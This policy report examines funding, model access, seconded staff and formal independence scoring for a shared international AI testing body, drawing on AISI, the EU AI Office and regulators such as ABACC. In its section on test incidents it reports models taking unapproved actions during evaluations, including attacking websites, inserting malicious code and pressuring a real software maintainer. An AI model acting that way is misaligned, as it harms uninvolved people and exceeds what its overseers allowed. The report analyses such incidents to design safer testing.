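
A body funded by a levy depends on whoever sets the rate instead of on its founders' budgets. Since 1992, for example, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. The fees are compulsory, but Congress has to renew them every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. The companies therefore get a regular say in how fast the agency works.

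An AI levy would also have few payers. If it raised €40 million in proportion to sales, a developer with 45% of sales would pay €18 million. That developer could not lawfully withhold the money over a bad result, though it could lobby for a lower rate or leave the market. A body with founders in several countries would need a levy law in each of them, and an agreement that developers don't pay more than once for the same test.

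Fees per test are the worst main source of income. A regulator that dislikes one report can order the next test elsewhere, and customers are unlikely to order tests whose results they would rather not see. The body can also sell tests to non-founders, but founders that rely on the joint-control exemption in EU procurement law must keep those sales under a fifth of its activity, which is less than €8 million on a turnover of €40 million.

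### Separating payment from the choice of tester

Developers currently choose and pay most outside evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that companies pay into a compulsory pooled fund, run by an administrator that neither the companies nor the testers help govern.

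A company would pay a fee in advance, scaled to the expected work, including the assessment's complexity and how much the model had changed. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would then assign a tester. It would check competence and security first, and compare prices only among the testers that passed. The company could object that a tester had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the tester at milestones, such as the delivery of evidence that others can inspect. No tester would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

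Kalkar and colleagues designed this arrangement to protect testers from companies, but it doesn't fully protect them from founders. The administrator has its own governance but sits under the body that licenses the testers. If the founders ran that body, they could again end up with influence over the money. Founders of a shared testing body should follow the same rule as the companies and pay into the fund without sitting on its committee.

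The plan's protected reserve would be particularly useful to a shared body. The fund would hold this money for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. If the medicines regulator disputed a finding about a chatbot it had approved, the body could pay a second team to check the finding, whether or not the regulator wanted it to.

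The existing models that Kalkar and colleagues draw on show that a body with its own income can still depend heavily on the authority above it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, is funded by compulsory fees on those companies, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approves its budget. The fees did not protect the board from politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, and the provision failed in the Senate only on procedural grounds. That summer the SEC's new chairman asked the board's chair to resign, and the chair left.

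A trust gives stronger protection while the money lasts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, initially put $130 million over six years into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before a contract ends early. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. Governments could copy this by paying in several years of contributions at once, though public finance rules usually discourage it.

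The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from two sources with different interests, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle manufacturers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. Neither side can easily claim that the other bought the findings. However, losing either source of funding would seriously harm the institute.

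### What governments give their AI institutes

Published budgets for AI institutes are hard to compare because they cover different periods. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 put government funding for the UK's AI Security Institute at £360 million (about $480 million) and reported that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would receive about $10 million that year. At face value, the UK figure is 48 times the American one.

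The comparison exaggerates the gap, because £360 million is a total for an unstated period and $10 million is for one year. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, and Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, uses about the same figure. At the newspaper's exchange rate that is $88 million, still roughly nine times the American budget.

The British totals are also hard to reconcile. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would get £240 million, but didn't give a period. At the current rate, that would last a little over three and a half years. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, also without giving a period. The two sums add up to the newspaper's figure of £360 million, but the newspaper printed it five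 months before the October announcement. Its figure may include money from the institute's first years.

| Institute | Amount | Date of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66 million | Undated; similar figure in September 2026 | One financial year |
| UK | £240 million | June 2025 | Spending Review settlement for several years |
| UK | £360 million | May 2026 | A total, period not stated |
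| UK | £120 million extra | October 2026 | Period not stated |
| US | $10 million | July 2026 | Fiscal year 2026 |
| US | $20 million | July 2026 | Each year, under a bill not yet law |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American centre's $10 million budget is the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years. A bill that would write the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know the right figure. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money in its annual spending laws.

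Each of the two institutes depends on a single government. Britain's AI Security Institute is the richer of the two and has a multi-year budget, but the government can reorganise it at will. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that ministers were moving it from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office. The move may well help the institute by bringing it closer to the centre of power. But the institute had no vote on it, and a different minister now argues for its money.

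### Money and credits from developers

The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. In July 2025 the UK government announced that Amazon Web Services would give it up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The following year, the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft, which took the fund to over £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

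This funding deserves attention because the institute tests OpenAI's models, but it is probably not cause for alarm. The money goes to research, not tests, and £5.6 million is small beside the institute's yearly budget of £66 million. No published evidence suggests that the money has softened a finding. The concern would be harder to dismiss if a shared testing body took the same money for its core work, because people could then ask whether it had influenced any favourable report on an OpenAI model.

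Model credits can become the larger part of a budget. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. If the lab uses all the credits, two thirds of its resources by stated value will come from two developers. A testing body with the same mix of funding would be judging its donors, whereas this lab's job is to detect biological threats.

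Credits also hide costs. Suppose a body with €40 million in cash runs its testing platform on €8 million of free computing a year. Its work costs €48 million, and when the credits end, it must find another €8 million or stop testing. Some of the African projects that Adan and colleagues examined relied on credits with an end date. A shared body could refuse credits from any company whose models it tests, publish the value of the others, and start replacing them with cash at least a year before they expire.

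### Controlling the budget

Income gives a body little autonomy if its founders decide how it spends each euro. The powers that matter most are approving the budget, moving money within it, setting pay and keeping unspent funds.

Founders who approve the budget line by line can weaken a test without changing the published method. If they cut the €600,000 that pays for elicitation, the tests will make models look safer. It is better for founders to approve only a total and a few broad headings. They also need a rule for when they cannot agree on a budget. When the EU fails to adopt a budget on time, its institutions can generally spend up to one twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. Without a similar rule, a founder that can block the budget can stop all of the body's work.

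A new model may appear in August, after the body has spent its testing money but while it still has €300,000 for travel and conferences. If the director needs five signatures to move that money to testing, people could be using the model for months before anyone tests it. The founders could let the director move up to a tenth of the budget between headings and report the change afterwards.

Founders can easily apply quiet pressure through pay. A founder that cannot change a finding can freeze salaries for three years, and the best evaluators will leave for developers. The UK institute pays up to £145,000 a year for jobs below senior level, according to The Indian Express, and supporters of a German state-owned company want that form mostly to escape federal pay limits. Founders could set a pay ceiling that rises with an outside wage index and leave individual salaries to the director.

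Many public bodies have to return unspent money at the end of the year, which encourages wasteful last-minute spending and prevents them from saving for a bad year. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to settle in advance what happens to unused balances and how the fund refills its reserve. A shared body could keep its surplus until the reserve reached an agreed level, then return the excess to its founders in proportion to what they paid.

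Founders are spending public money and have a right to know where it went. An independent auditor can check the accounts each year and publish the results, and parliaments can question the director about waste. Because these checks happen after the money is spent, founders can't use them to block a particular test by withholding its funding.

Approval is harder, because someone must decide whether €40 million is a reasonable total. Kalkar and colleagues assign this decision to a publicly accountable body that neither provides the money nor does the testing. In one country, a parliamentary committee could do this. No such committee exists across borders, so the founders' national audit offices might have to give a joint opinion before the founders vote. Founders relying on joint control would still adopt the total themselves.

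### How banking and aviation bodies get their money

The European Banking Authority (EBA) gets about 60% of its budget from national supervisors and about 40% from the EU. Its founding law divides the national part according to countries' former voting weights in the EU's Council. Germany had 29 of the present members' 323 votes, so it pays about 9% of the national part, or 5.4% of the whole budget.

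Under the same formula, Denmark pays about 1.3% and Estonia about 0.7%, so neither could have threatened the EBA financially over the Danske Bank investigation. These small shares protected the EBA's budget, but they didn't stop the supervisors from voting down the draft finding.

The EU's 40% is by far the largest single share. Parliament and the Council set it each year in the EU budget, on a proposal from the Commission, which can also ask the EBA to investigate. In 2017 the Commission proposed replacing the national contributions with charges on financial firms. Lawmakers left the proposal out of the final reform, so national supervisors still jointly pay most of the EBA's budget.

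In several regions, states that cannot each afford enough aviation inspectors have set up a joint safety oversight organisation to help check airlines, aircraft and airports. Many of these organisations have had persistent trouble finding steady funding.

The East African Community's aviation safety agency relies on equal contributions from its member states. This stops any one country from dominating, but Burundi must contribute as much as Kenya. The Community itself has struggled for years with late and missing payments, above all from its poorest members. Keeping each founder's share small does not protect a shared body if several founders fall behind at once.

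The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, which island states created by treaty in the 2000s, planned to fund itself largely through inspection fees. Its members bought fewer inspections than it had expected, and it needed help from development banks, including a World Bank reform project that began in 2013. The case shows the weakness of charging per test, because the office had to keep inspectors on staff all year while its income depended on how many inspections a few small governments ordered.

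Central America's aviation safety agency gets its money through a regional air navigation corporation, which charges airlines for using the airspace. That income doesn't pass through the members' yearly budgets, but it depends on traffic, and airspace charges collapsed worldwide in 2020 when flights stopped. The EU's aviation safety agency gets most of its income from fees paid by manufacturers and airlines, and it can carry unspent fees into later years. It also receives a contribution from the EU budget.

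These cases differ in more than funding. The Pacific states are small and remote, while the European agency serves one of the world's largest aircraft industries, and its fees have worked partly because its customers are rich. Like those customers, the companies an AI testing body would test could easily afford a levy.

### How much one founder can safely pay

A founder's share is too large when the body could not meet its existing commitments without it. Committed costs are those the body cannot cut within a year, such as permanent salaries, rent and multi-year computing leases. Let *c* be the fraction of the budget that is committed, and *s* the share that one founder pays. If that founder stops paying, the remaining income is 1 − *s* of the budget, and it has to cover at least *c*. So the body can bear the loss without cutting committed costs only if

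*s* ≤ 1 − *c*.

If a body has a budget of €40 million and has committed 70% of it, or €28 million, no founder can safely contribute more than 30%. If one founder contributed 40%, or €16 million, and then left, the remaining €24 million would fall €4 million short of the body's commitments every year.

The ceiling falls as commitments rise, so founders who pay equal shares need more partners to stay below it. The last two columns below assume the same €40 million budget and the loss of a founder that pays 40% of it.

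| Committed share of the budget | Highest safe share for one founder | Fewest founders, if all pay equally | Yearly shortfall | Reserve to cover two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 | None | None |
| 60% | 40% | 3 | None | None |
| 70% | 30% | 4 | €4 million | €8 million |
| 80% | 20% | 5 | €8 million | €16 million |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | €12 million | €24 million |

With 70% of its budget committed, the body could use a reserve of €8 million to cover the gap for two years after a founder left, in which it could find another founder or let some leases expire. Saving 5% of its budget, or €2 million, a year would build that reserve in four years. Until then, founders could promise to give two years' notice and keep paying during it. A departing founder would then pay €32 million, four times the gap. An exit payment of €8 million would cover the gap at a lower cost to the founder.

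A cash reserve protects a shared body better than its members' promises to keep paying. The United States, the largest funder of the World Health Organization (WHO), gave a year's notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026 with about $260 million in dues unpaid. The WHO had to cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, although other donors' cuts also played a part. Governments are hard to sue for unpaid contributions, so a shared body should start building its reserve in its first year and treat the notice period as a supplement.

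A cap on each founder's share removes the gap. Suppose the largest of five founders pays 40% and the other four pay 15% each, or €6 million. With a 30% cap, the largest pays €12 million and the others €7 million each. If the largest then leaves, the other four still pay €28 million, exactly enough for the committed costs. Each smaller founder would pay €1 million more a year, though, and some may refuse.

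But if a founder that contributes exactly 30% leaves, the body still loses all €12 million of its uncommitted spending. It would keep its staff and computers but have no money for translators, outside experts and repeat tests. A founder could use this as a threat. A 20% cap would leave €4 million for such work and is a better target where the body has enough founders.

The calculation treats founders as separate payers, but often they are not. If a founder with 30% and another with 17.5% belong to the same government and leave together, the body is €7 million short each year. If four regulators in one country all get their money from the same finance ministry, the ministry's real share is 100%, whatever shares the statutes list, and no cap helps. Such a body needs a levy that does not pass through the ministry's budget, or a reserve large enough to last until parliament can step in.

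The largest share of the budget that one founder can safely provide also falls if committed costs grow faster than the grant. Suppose the grant stays at €40 million for five years while committed costs grow from €28 million by 5% a year, because developers' job offers push up the pay of good evaluators. By the fifth year, those costs would reach €34 million, or 85% of the budget, and the safe share would have halved to 15%. A founder still paying 30%, which was safe at the start, would then leave a gap of €6 million a year if it withdrew. Founders should therefore link the grant to wages and recalculate the safe share whenever the body signs a long computing lease.

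## Securing models, computing power and staff

A shared testing body can spend its budget on offices, translators and rented computers, but it can't buy unreleased AI models, because developers don't sell them to testers. Even if its director has a fixed term, a protected budget and sole control over publication, the body could spend the year waiting for a model that never arrives. The people who know how to test the model could also be employees of one of the body's founders, due to return there in the spring.

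### Three routes to a model

A testing body needs nobody's permission to use an open-weight model. For other models, it has three routes.

| Route | Who can block it | When access usually starts | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's consent | The developer, or a government that leans on it | Often before release | Nothing, except bad publicity |
| A founder's legal powers | The founder, by not using them | Usually at release | The founder can fine the developer |
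| The body's own legal right | Nobody lawfully, though a developer can go to court | Whenever the law sets | The body, or a court at its request, can enforce access |

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both rely on developers to provide models voluntarily. Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to provide models for testing before release, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The 2024 American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

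Voluntary agreements often give testing bodies earlier access to models than legal duties do, and a willing developer's engineers will help explain odd results. But the developer can stop cooperating at any time. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he would turn the country's voluntary agreements into legal duties, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Nineteen months later, news reports were still describing the agreements as voluntary.

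A founder's powers are firmer, but they help only if the founder is willing to use them. A medicines regulator that has approved a chatbot, for example, can protect its decision by never asking the developer for access. The founders could prevent this by agreeing that, when the director requests a model, the founder with the relevant power must demand it within ten working days.

Giving the body its own legal right of access to models is the safest option but takes the longest, especially across borders, where every founding country's parliament has to grant the right.

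### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission has had the right to access general-purpose AI models for evaluation since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office exercises that right. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the board of national authorities. A request for access must state the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

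Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the machines that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which helps keep the test questions out of the next model's training. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

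The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for refusing access at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The article lists refusal among the breaches subject to the 3% limit, although Christoph (2026) gives the limit for refusing access as 1% in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

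The AI Office's power to obtain models may not cover those that haven't been released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no right to a model still in the laboratory, which is the kind AISI gets by asking. The Commission could reply that developers already have to notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. A court may have to decide whether the power applies.

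So far the office has moved cautiously. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers kept for when talks are not enough. The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. All of them asked for information, a step short of asking for a model.

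The unit behind these powers is small. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Other reports from the same days put the safety unit at 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) or 37 (tportal, *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*). AP reported that the office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares notes that those posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph mentions a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AISI already has more staff than that, although it cannot issue fines.

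Hiring has also been slow. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes much of the recruitment delay to rigid EU pay scales that compete badly with private AI salaries.

### Borrowing the AI Office's powers

A shared testing body could ease the AI Office's staff shortage and, in return, draw on powers it would not have itself. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission normally finds them through an open call, which it can also use to draw up a standing list.

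When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, whether the expert has worked for the Commission before, and what contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous twelve months. None of these factors concerns independence from governments, so on a plain reading a body founded by Dutch and Polish regulators could apply, though the Commission might disagree.

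The contract rule could be a problem for a shared testing body that already gets models by consent, because it has signed agreements with the developers it would be evaluating. The Commission would have to weigh those agreements. Developers may also submit objections to an expert, and a body that uses their free computing credits would give them an easy reason to object.

An appointment would also give the body little freedom. The Commission would choose the model and could end the appointment if it doubted the body's independence or security. Confidentiality duties would probably stop the body from publishing its findings without the Commission's agreement.

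The European Commission's *Article 75* describes a more limited form of sharing. Suppose Portugal's regulator can't finish investigating a recruitment system because it lacks information about the underlying model. It can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information, and the office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The regulator might then share the information with a testing body, if the confidentiality rules allowed it, but it would not receive the model itself.

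Under the same article, the Commission must hand pre-market tests of certain high-risk systems to notified bodies, which are organisations licensed to certify products. If a notified body does the work inadequately, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect. A shared body that borrows powers could lose them just as quickly, so it should ask for the right to finish any test it has started and to keep the results.

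EU governments can't easily solve this by lending their own powers. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so national regulators have no equivalent powers to lend.

### Washington asks developers to wait

In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in writing that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. By 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

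Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

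This was formally a request, but Anthropic had good reason to treat it as an order. Earlier in the year, the administration had blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds and restored it after weeks of negotiation. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts that conduct with the White House's position that companies take part voluntarily.

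The administration reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the change in a speech the next day. He had lobbied for it and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that a journalist asked Narayan whether the deal would last, and he replied that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

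The American reasoning was understandable. If a new model can find security holes in government systems, the government may well want a few weeks' head start to fix them. But AISI had no agreed limit on the delay and could appeal only to ministers.

### Founders without developers of their own

Britain had the best-funded institute of its kind, a close alliance with the United States and a minister willing to lobby. A body founded by, say, Portugal, Kenya and New Zealand would have none of these. If eight of the ten models on its joint list came from American developers, one request from the US government could stop 80% of the year's work.

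A separate agreement with the host government seems better than inviting it to join the founders. Membership would give the host a reason to keep access open, but it would also give it a vote, and the host could still ask its companies to wait. Under a separate agreement, the host could test a model first, for up to 30 days, after which developers would be free to share it with the body.

The founders can also make testing a condition of sale in each of their countries, so that a developer that kept its model from the testers would lose customers in all of them. Small countries would gain most from acting together, because a developer might skip Portugal alone but would be less likely to skip ten countries. The condition would not cover a model that a developer uses internally or sells only at home.

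Bloomberg reported that Anthropic did not at first explain to AISI why it had not shared the model. An access agreement could require the developer to tell the body whenever a government asks it to withhold a model. The body could then publish a yearly list of models it requested and did not receive. Without such a list, the public might assume that a model has no report because the testers saw no reason to test it.

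### Where the test runs

Access also depends on computing power. The developer of a closed model usually owns the machines it runs on, and can slow a test without refusing access. Suppose a body needs 12,000 runs of half an hour each. The test takes two and a half days if the developer allows 100 runs at once, but 25 days if it allows only 10, and the model may be on sale before the report is ready. For this reason, the EU regulation lets the Commission specify minimum speed and capacity. A body that relies on the developer's consent needs the same minimums in its contract.

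A small body could rent or own enough hardware to run a large open-weight model. Llama-3.1 405B, the model in the 2024 pilot, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on one server with eight chips of 141 gigabytes each. Thousands of simultaneous agent runs would need many such servers.

A founder may offer time on its national supercomputer instead, but it can then move the body's jobs down the queue, and its technicians may see the results before the body's director does. In the joint exercises, Kenya wrote tasks that only Singapore ran. A shared body should keep its own copies of the questions, scoring code and logs, and should run at least one test a year on a second supplier's machines to make sure it can switch.

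### Staff on loan

Founders can lend people much faster than a new body can hire them. In a secondment, an employee works for another organisation for a fixed time but keeps their original job. The European Commission uses many national experts on these terms. They may not take instructions from their own governments while there, but their home employers keep paying their salaries.

Evaluators on loan from a national regulator may feel pressure to soften their findings even if nobody contacts them. Suppose a medicines regulator lends an evaluator to the shared body for two years. With fourteen months left, she finds that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses. When she returns, she will work for the person who approved the chatbot, and the regulator will decide her promotions for the next thirty years.

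A ban on instructions does not help Ana much, so the secondment agreement has to protect her career. The director of the shared body should give her orders and write her appraisals, and the regulator should have to count those appraisals towards promotion. She needs a guaranteed post to return to, at the same grade or higher, in a department that had no part in approving the models she tested. The regulator should not be able to recall her early. A four-year term would let her finish long tests, and she should be free to apply for a permanent job at the body.

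The regulator may not want to lose a good evaluator for four years, so it may send someone it can easily spare. The director should therefore choose from several candidates and be able to refuse all of them. The regulator benefits when the evaluator returns, because it then has someone who knows how the shared body works and can tell when one of its reports is wrong.

### How ABACC uses its founders' people

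Argentina and Brazil found another solution for nuclear inspection. After years of building trust between their leaders, they set up a joint agency on 18 July 1991, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), to check that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Asan Institute's *Transparency and Confidence Building in a Nuclear Weapons Free Zone* traces this trust-building to the 1980s.

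Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. ABACC has 98 inspectors. About half come from each country and none are permanent staff, according to *ABACC and the safeguards regional system* (2019). The governing commission has two members from each country, and each technical area has one officer of each nationality. According to NTI, the agency chooses the inspectors for its missions and evaluates their work. It also trains them. Under the founding agreement, inspectors answer only to the agency's secretariat during missions.

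The arrangement largely removes Ana's problem. An Argentine engineer who finds uranium missing at a Brazilian plant goes home to an Argentine employer, which has no reason to resent the finding. The two countries could still quietly agree to go easy on each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency guards against that, since it is responsible under a four-party agreement for applying its own safeguards in both countries.

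The equivalent rule for AI testing is that nobody on loan from a founder tests a model which that founder has approved. Suppose four founding regulators each lend five evaluators. If one regulator has approved a model, 15 of the 20 evaluators can still test it, but if all four have, none can. All four are likely to have approved a popular chatbot. The body therefore needs permanent evaluators of its own, perhaps a dozen, to test such models. It also needs an outside team to repeat some tests, as the atomic agency does for ABACC.

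Some of ABACC's success won't carry over to a shared AI testing body. Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and each had a real interest in detecting the other's violations, which two regulators in the same country lack. The two governments also control access to the sites that ABACC inspects, whereas AI models mostly belong to companies, often in countries that did not found the testing body.

Nuclear inspectors can follow a manual that changes slowly, because much of their work is measuring material and comparing it with records. AI test methods change within months, so an evaluator who visits for two weeks a year would spend most of that time catching up. Visiting staff would suit tasks such as marking answers in their own language or repeating a finished test.

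### When a test causes harm outside the laboratory

A model can now do damage during a test. In August 2026, according to *ΗΠΑ* on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, AISI disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions in its evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. In a test that July, an Anthropic model had acted against a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reported that no harm had resulted. According to Anthropic's own assessment, also from October, the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

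If the maintainer had lost money, it is not obvious whether the tester or the developer should have paid. The tester controlled the internet connection, but the developer had supplied the model and probably knew more about how it behaved. Courts in most countries would ask who could have foreseen and prevented the harm, and the answer might well be both. A contract can divide the cost between the tester and the developer, but it can't take away the maintainer's right to sue either one.

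When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Now that AISI has reported this, a tester who relies on instructions alone could hardly call an attack unforeseeable. Cutting the model's internet connection, or letting it reach only a copy of the internet, is a much better safeguard.

If a shared body's test causes harm, the victim could face several more defendants, such as the founding countries that requested the test, own the servers or lent the evaluator. The victim may live in a country that is not a founder, and a treaty body may be immune from its courts. It would be fairer for the body to accept all outside claims itself, waive its immunity for them, and recover money from any developer that hid a known danger. Evaluators should not be personally liable unless they meant to cause harm.

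How the founders share the cost of claims also affects independence. Suppose a claim comes to €10 million and insurance pays €6 million. If the founder that owns the servers has to pay the remaining €4 million alone, it will want to approve every risky test beforehand, and it will probably refuse the cybersecurity tests that matter most. If five founders split the €4 million equally, each pays €800,000 and none has a special reason to ask for a veto.

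The founders also need to decide who investigates incidents. After the July incident, the tester and the developer each published an account, and both had a reputation to protect. In aviation, an authority that neither runs nor regulates the airline investigates crashes. A shared body could name an outside investigator in its statutes, with a right to see the logs, before it runs its first test.

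## Assessing independence on paper

A reviewer can start assessing a shared body's independence before it has tested anything, because its founders have to write down most of its safeguards. The statutes specify who appoints the director, the budget shows who pays, and the contracts and secondment agreements determine who controls the models and the testers. Political scientists have scored the statutes of ordinary regulators for more than twenty years, and a reviewer can borrow much of their method. Their scores measure only formal independence, so a body that scores well may still give in to a founder.

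### Gilardi's five groups of questions

*Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) introduced the index that most later researchers have adapted. Gilardi built it to help explain why European governments gave some regulators more freedom than others. He used 21 questions in five groups and scored each answer from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent).

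| Group | Questions | An answer that scores 1 | An answer that scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Six: length of term, who appoints, dismissal, other government posts, renewal, whether the head must be independent | A term of over eight years | No fixed term |
| Board members | The same six | No renewal | Renewal more than once |
| Relationship with government and parliament | Four: whether the law states the agency's independence, reports to government, reports to parliament, who can overturn decisions | Only a court can overturn a decision | The government can overturn any decision |
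| Money and organisation | Four: source of the budget, control of the budget, internal organisation, staff | Income from outside government | Income from government only |
| Regulatory powers | One: who regulates the sector | The agency alone | The agency only gives advice |

Many answers fall in between. A six-year term for the head scores 0.8, a five-year term 0.6, and a four-year term 0.4. The reviewer averages the scores within each group, then averages the five group scores.

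Gilardi gave the groups equal weight because he saw no way of combining them that wasn't arbitrary. Oddly, this makes the single question about regulatory powers a fifth of the total and the rule on dismissing the head a thirtieth. A testing body that publishes findings but leaves remedies to its founders, as most founders will probably want, could score 0 on powers, which would limit its total to 0.8. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, concede that the coding is "to some extent arbitrary".

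The 2002 study covered 33 regulators in seven countries. Italy's energy authority scored 0.75, among the highest, and Germany's medicines agency scored 0.21. Where a ministry regulated directly, the score was 0. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) extended the sample to 106 regulators in 17 countries, with an average score of 0.41 and a maximum of 0.83. About a fifth were ministries that scored 0, and without them the average is about 0.52.

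Regulators of telecoms and electricity were on average about twice as independent as those dealing with medicines, food and the environment. Gilardi attributes this to governments' need to reassure investors, who can't get their money back out of a power station if ministers change the rules. Safety regulators have less need to attract investment. A reviewer who wants a benchmark for an AI testing body should therefore compare it with medicines and food agencies, though this is a fairly low bar.

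### Letting the answers set the weights

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, object that Gilardi and others confuse an agency's independence, meaning how freely it can use its powers, with how many powers it has. They also object to treating a gap in the law as a sign of weakness, and to assuming that the steps between answers are equal. For example, allowing a second term probably does more damage to independence than allowing a third, because someone who has already served two terms may want to retire anyway.

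Their alternative comes from the statistics of school exams. Some exam questions are harder than others, and some reveal very little about what a pupil knows. With enough pupils and questions, a statistician can estimate both from the pattern of answers. Hanretty and Koop treat each agency as a pupil and each legal provision as a question:

*x* = *α* + *βθ* + error

*θ* is the agency's independence, which nobody can observe directly, and *α* reflects how readily agencies in general score high on the question. The important number is *β*, which measures how closely the answers follow independence. If *β* is near zero, the question measures something else. A higher *x* puts the agency's answer in a higher category, and the model estimates the boundaries between categories instead of spacing them evenly.

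Hanretty and Koop invited 502 agencies in seven sectors to take part and used data from 175. They also read the statutes of twenty European competition authorities. Their reading agreed fairly well with the agencies' own answers, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the results may not hold for agencies in poorer countries.

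Hanretty and Koop dropped four questions whose *β* was negative or close to zero: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to parliament, and whether it regulates its sector alone. The most informative question was about the length of board members' terms. Agencies whose statutes had no rule on dismissal could be more independent than agencies with an explicit but weak one.

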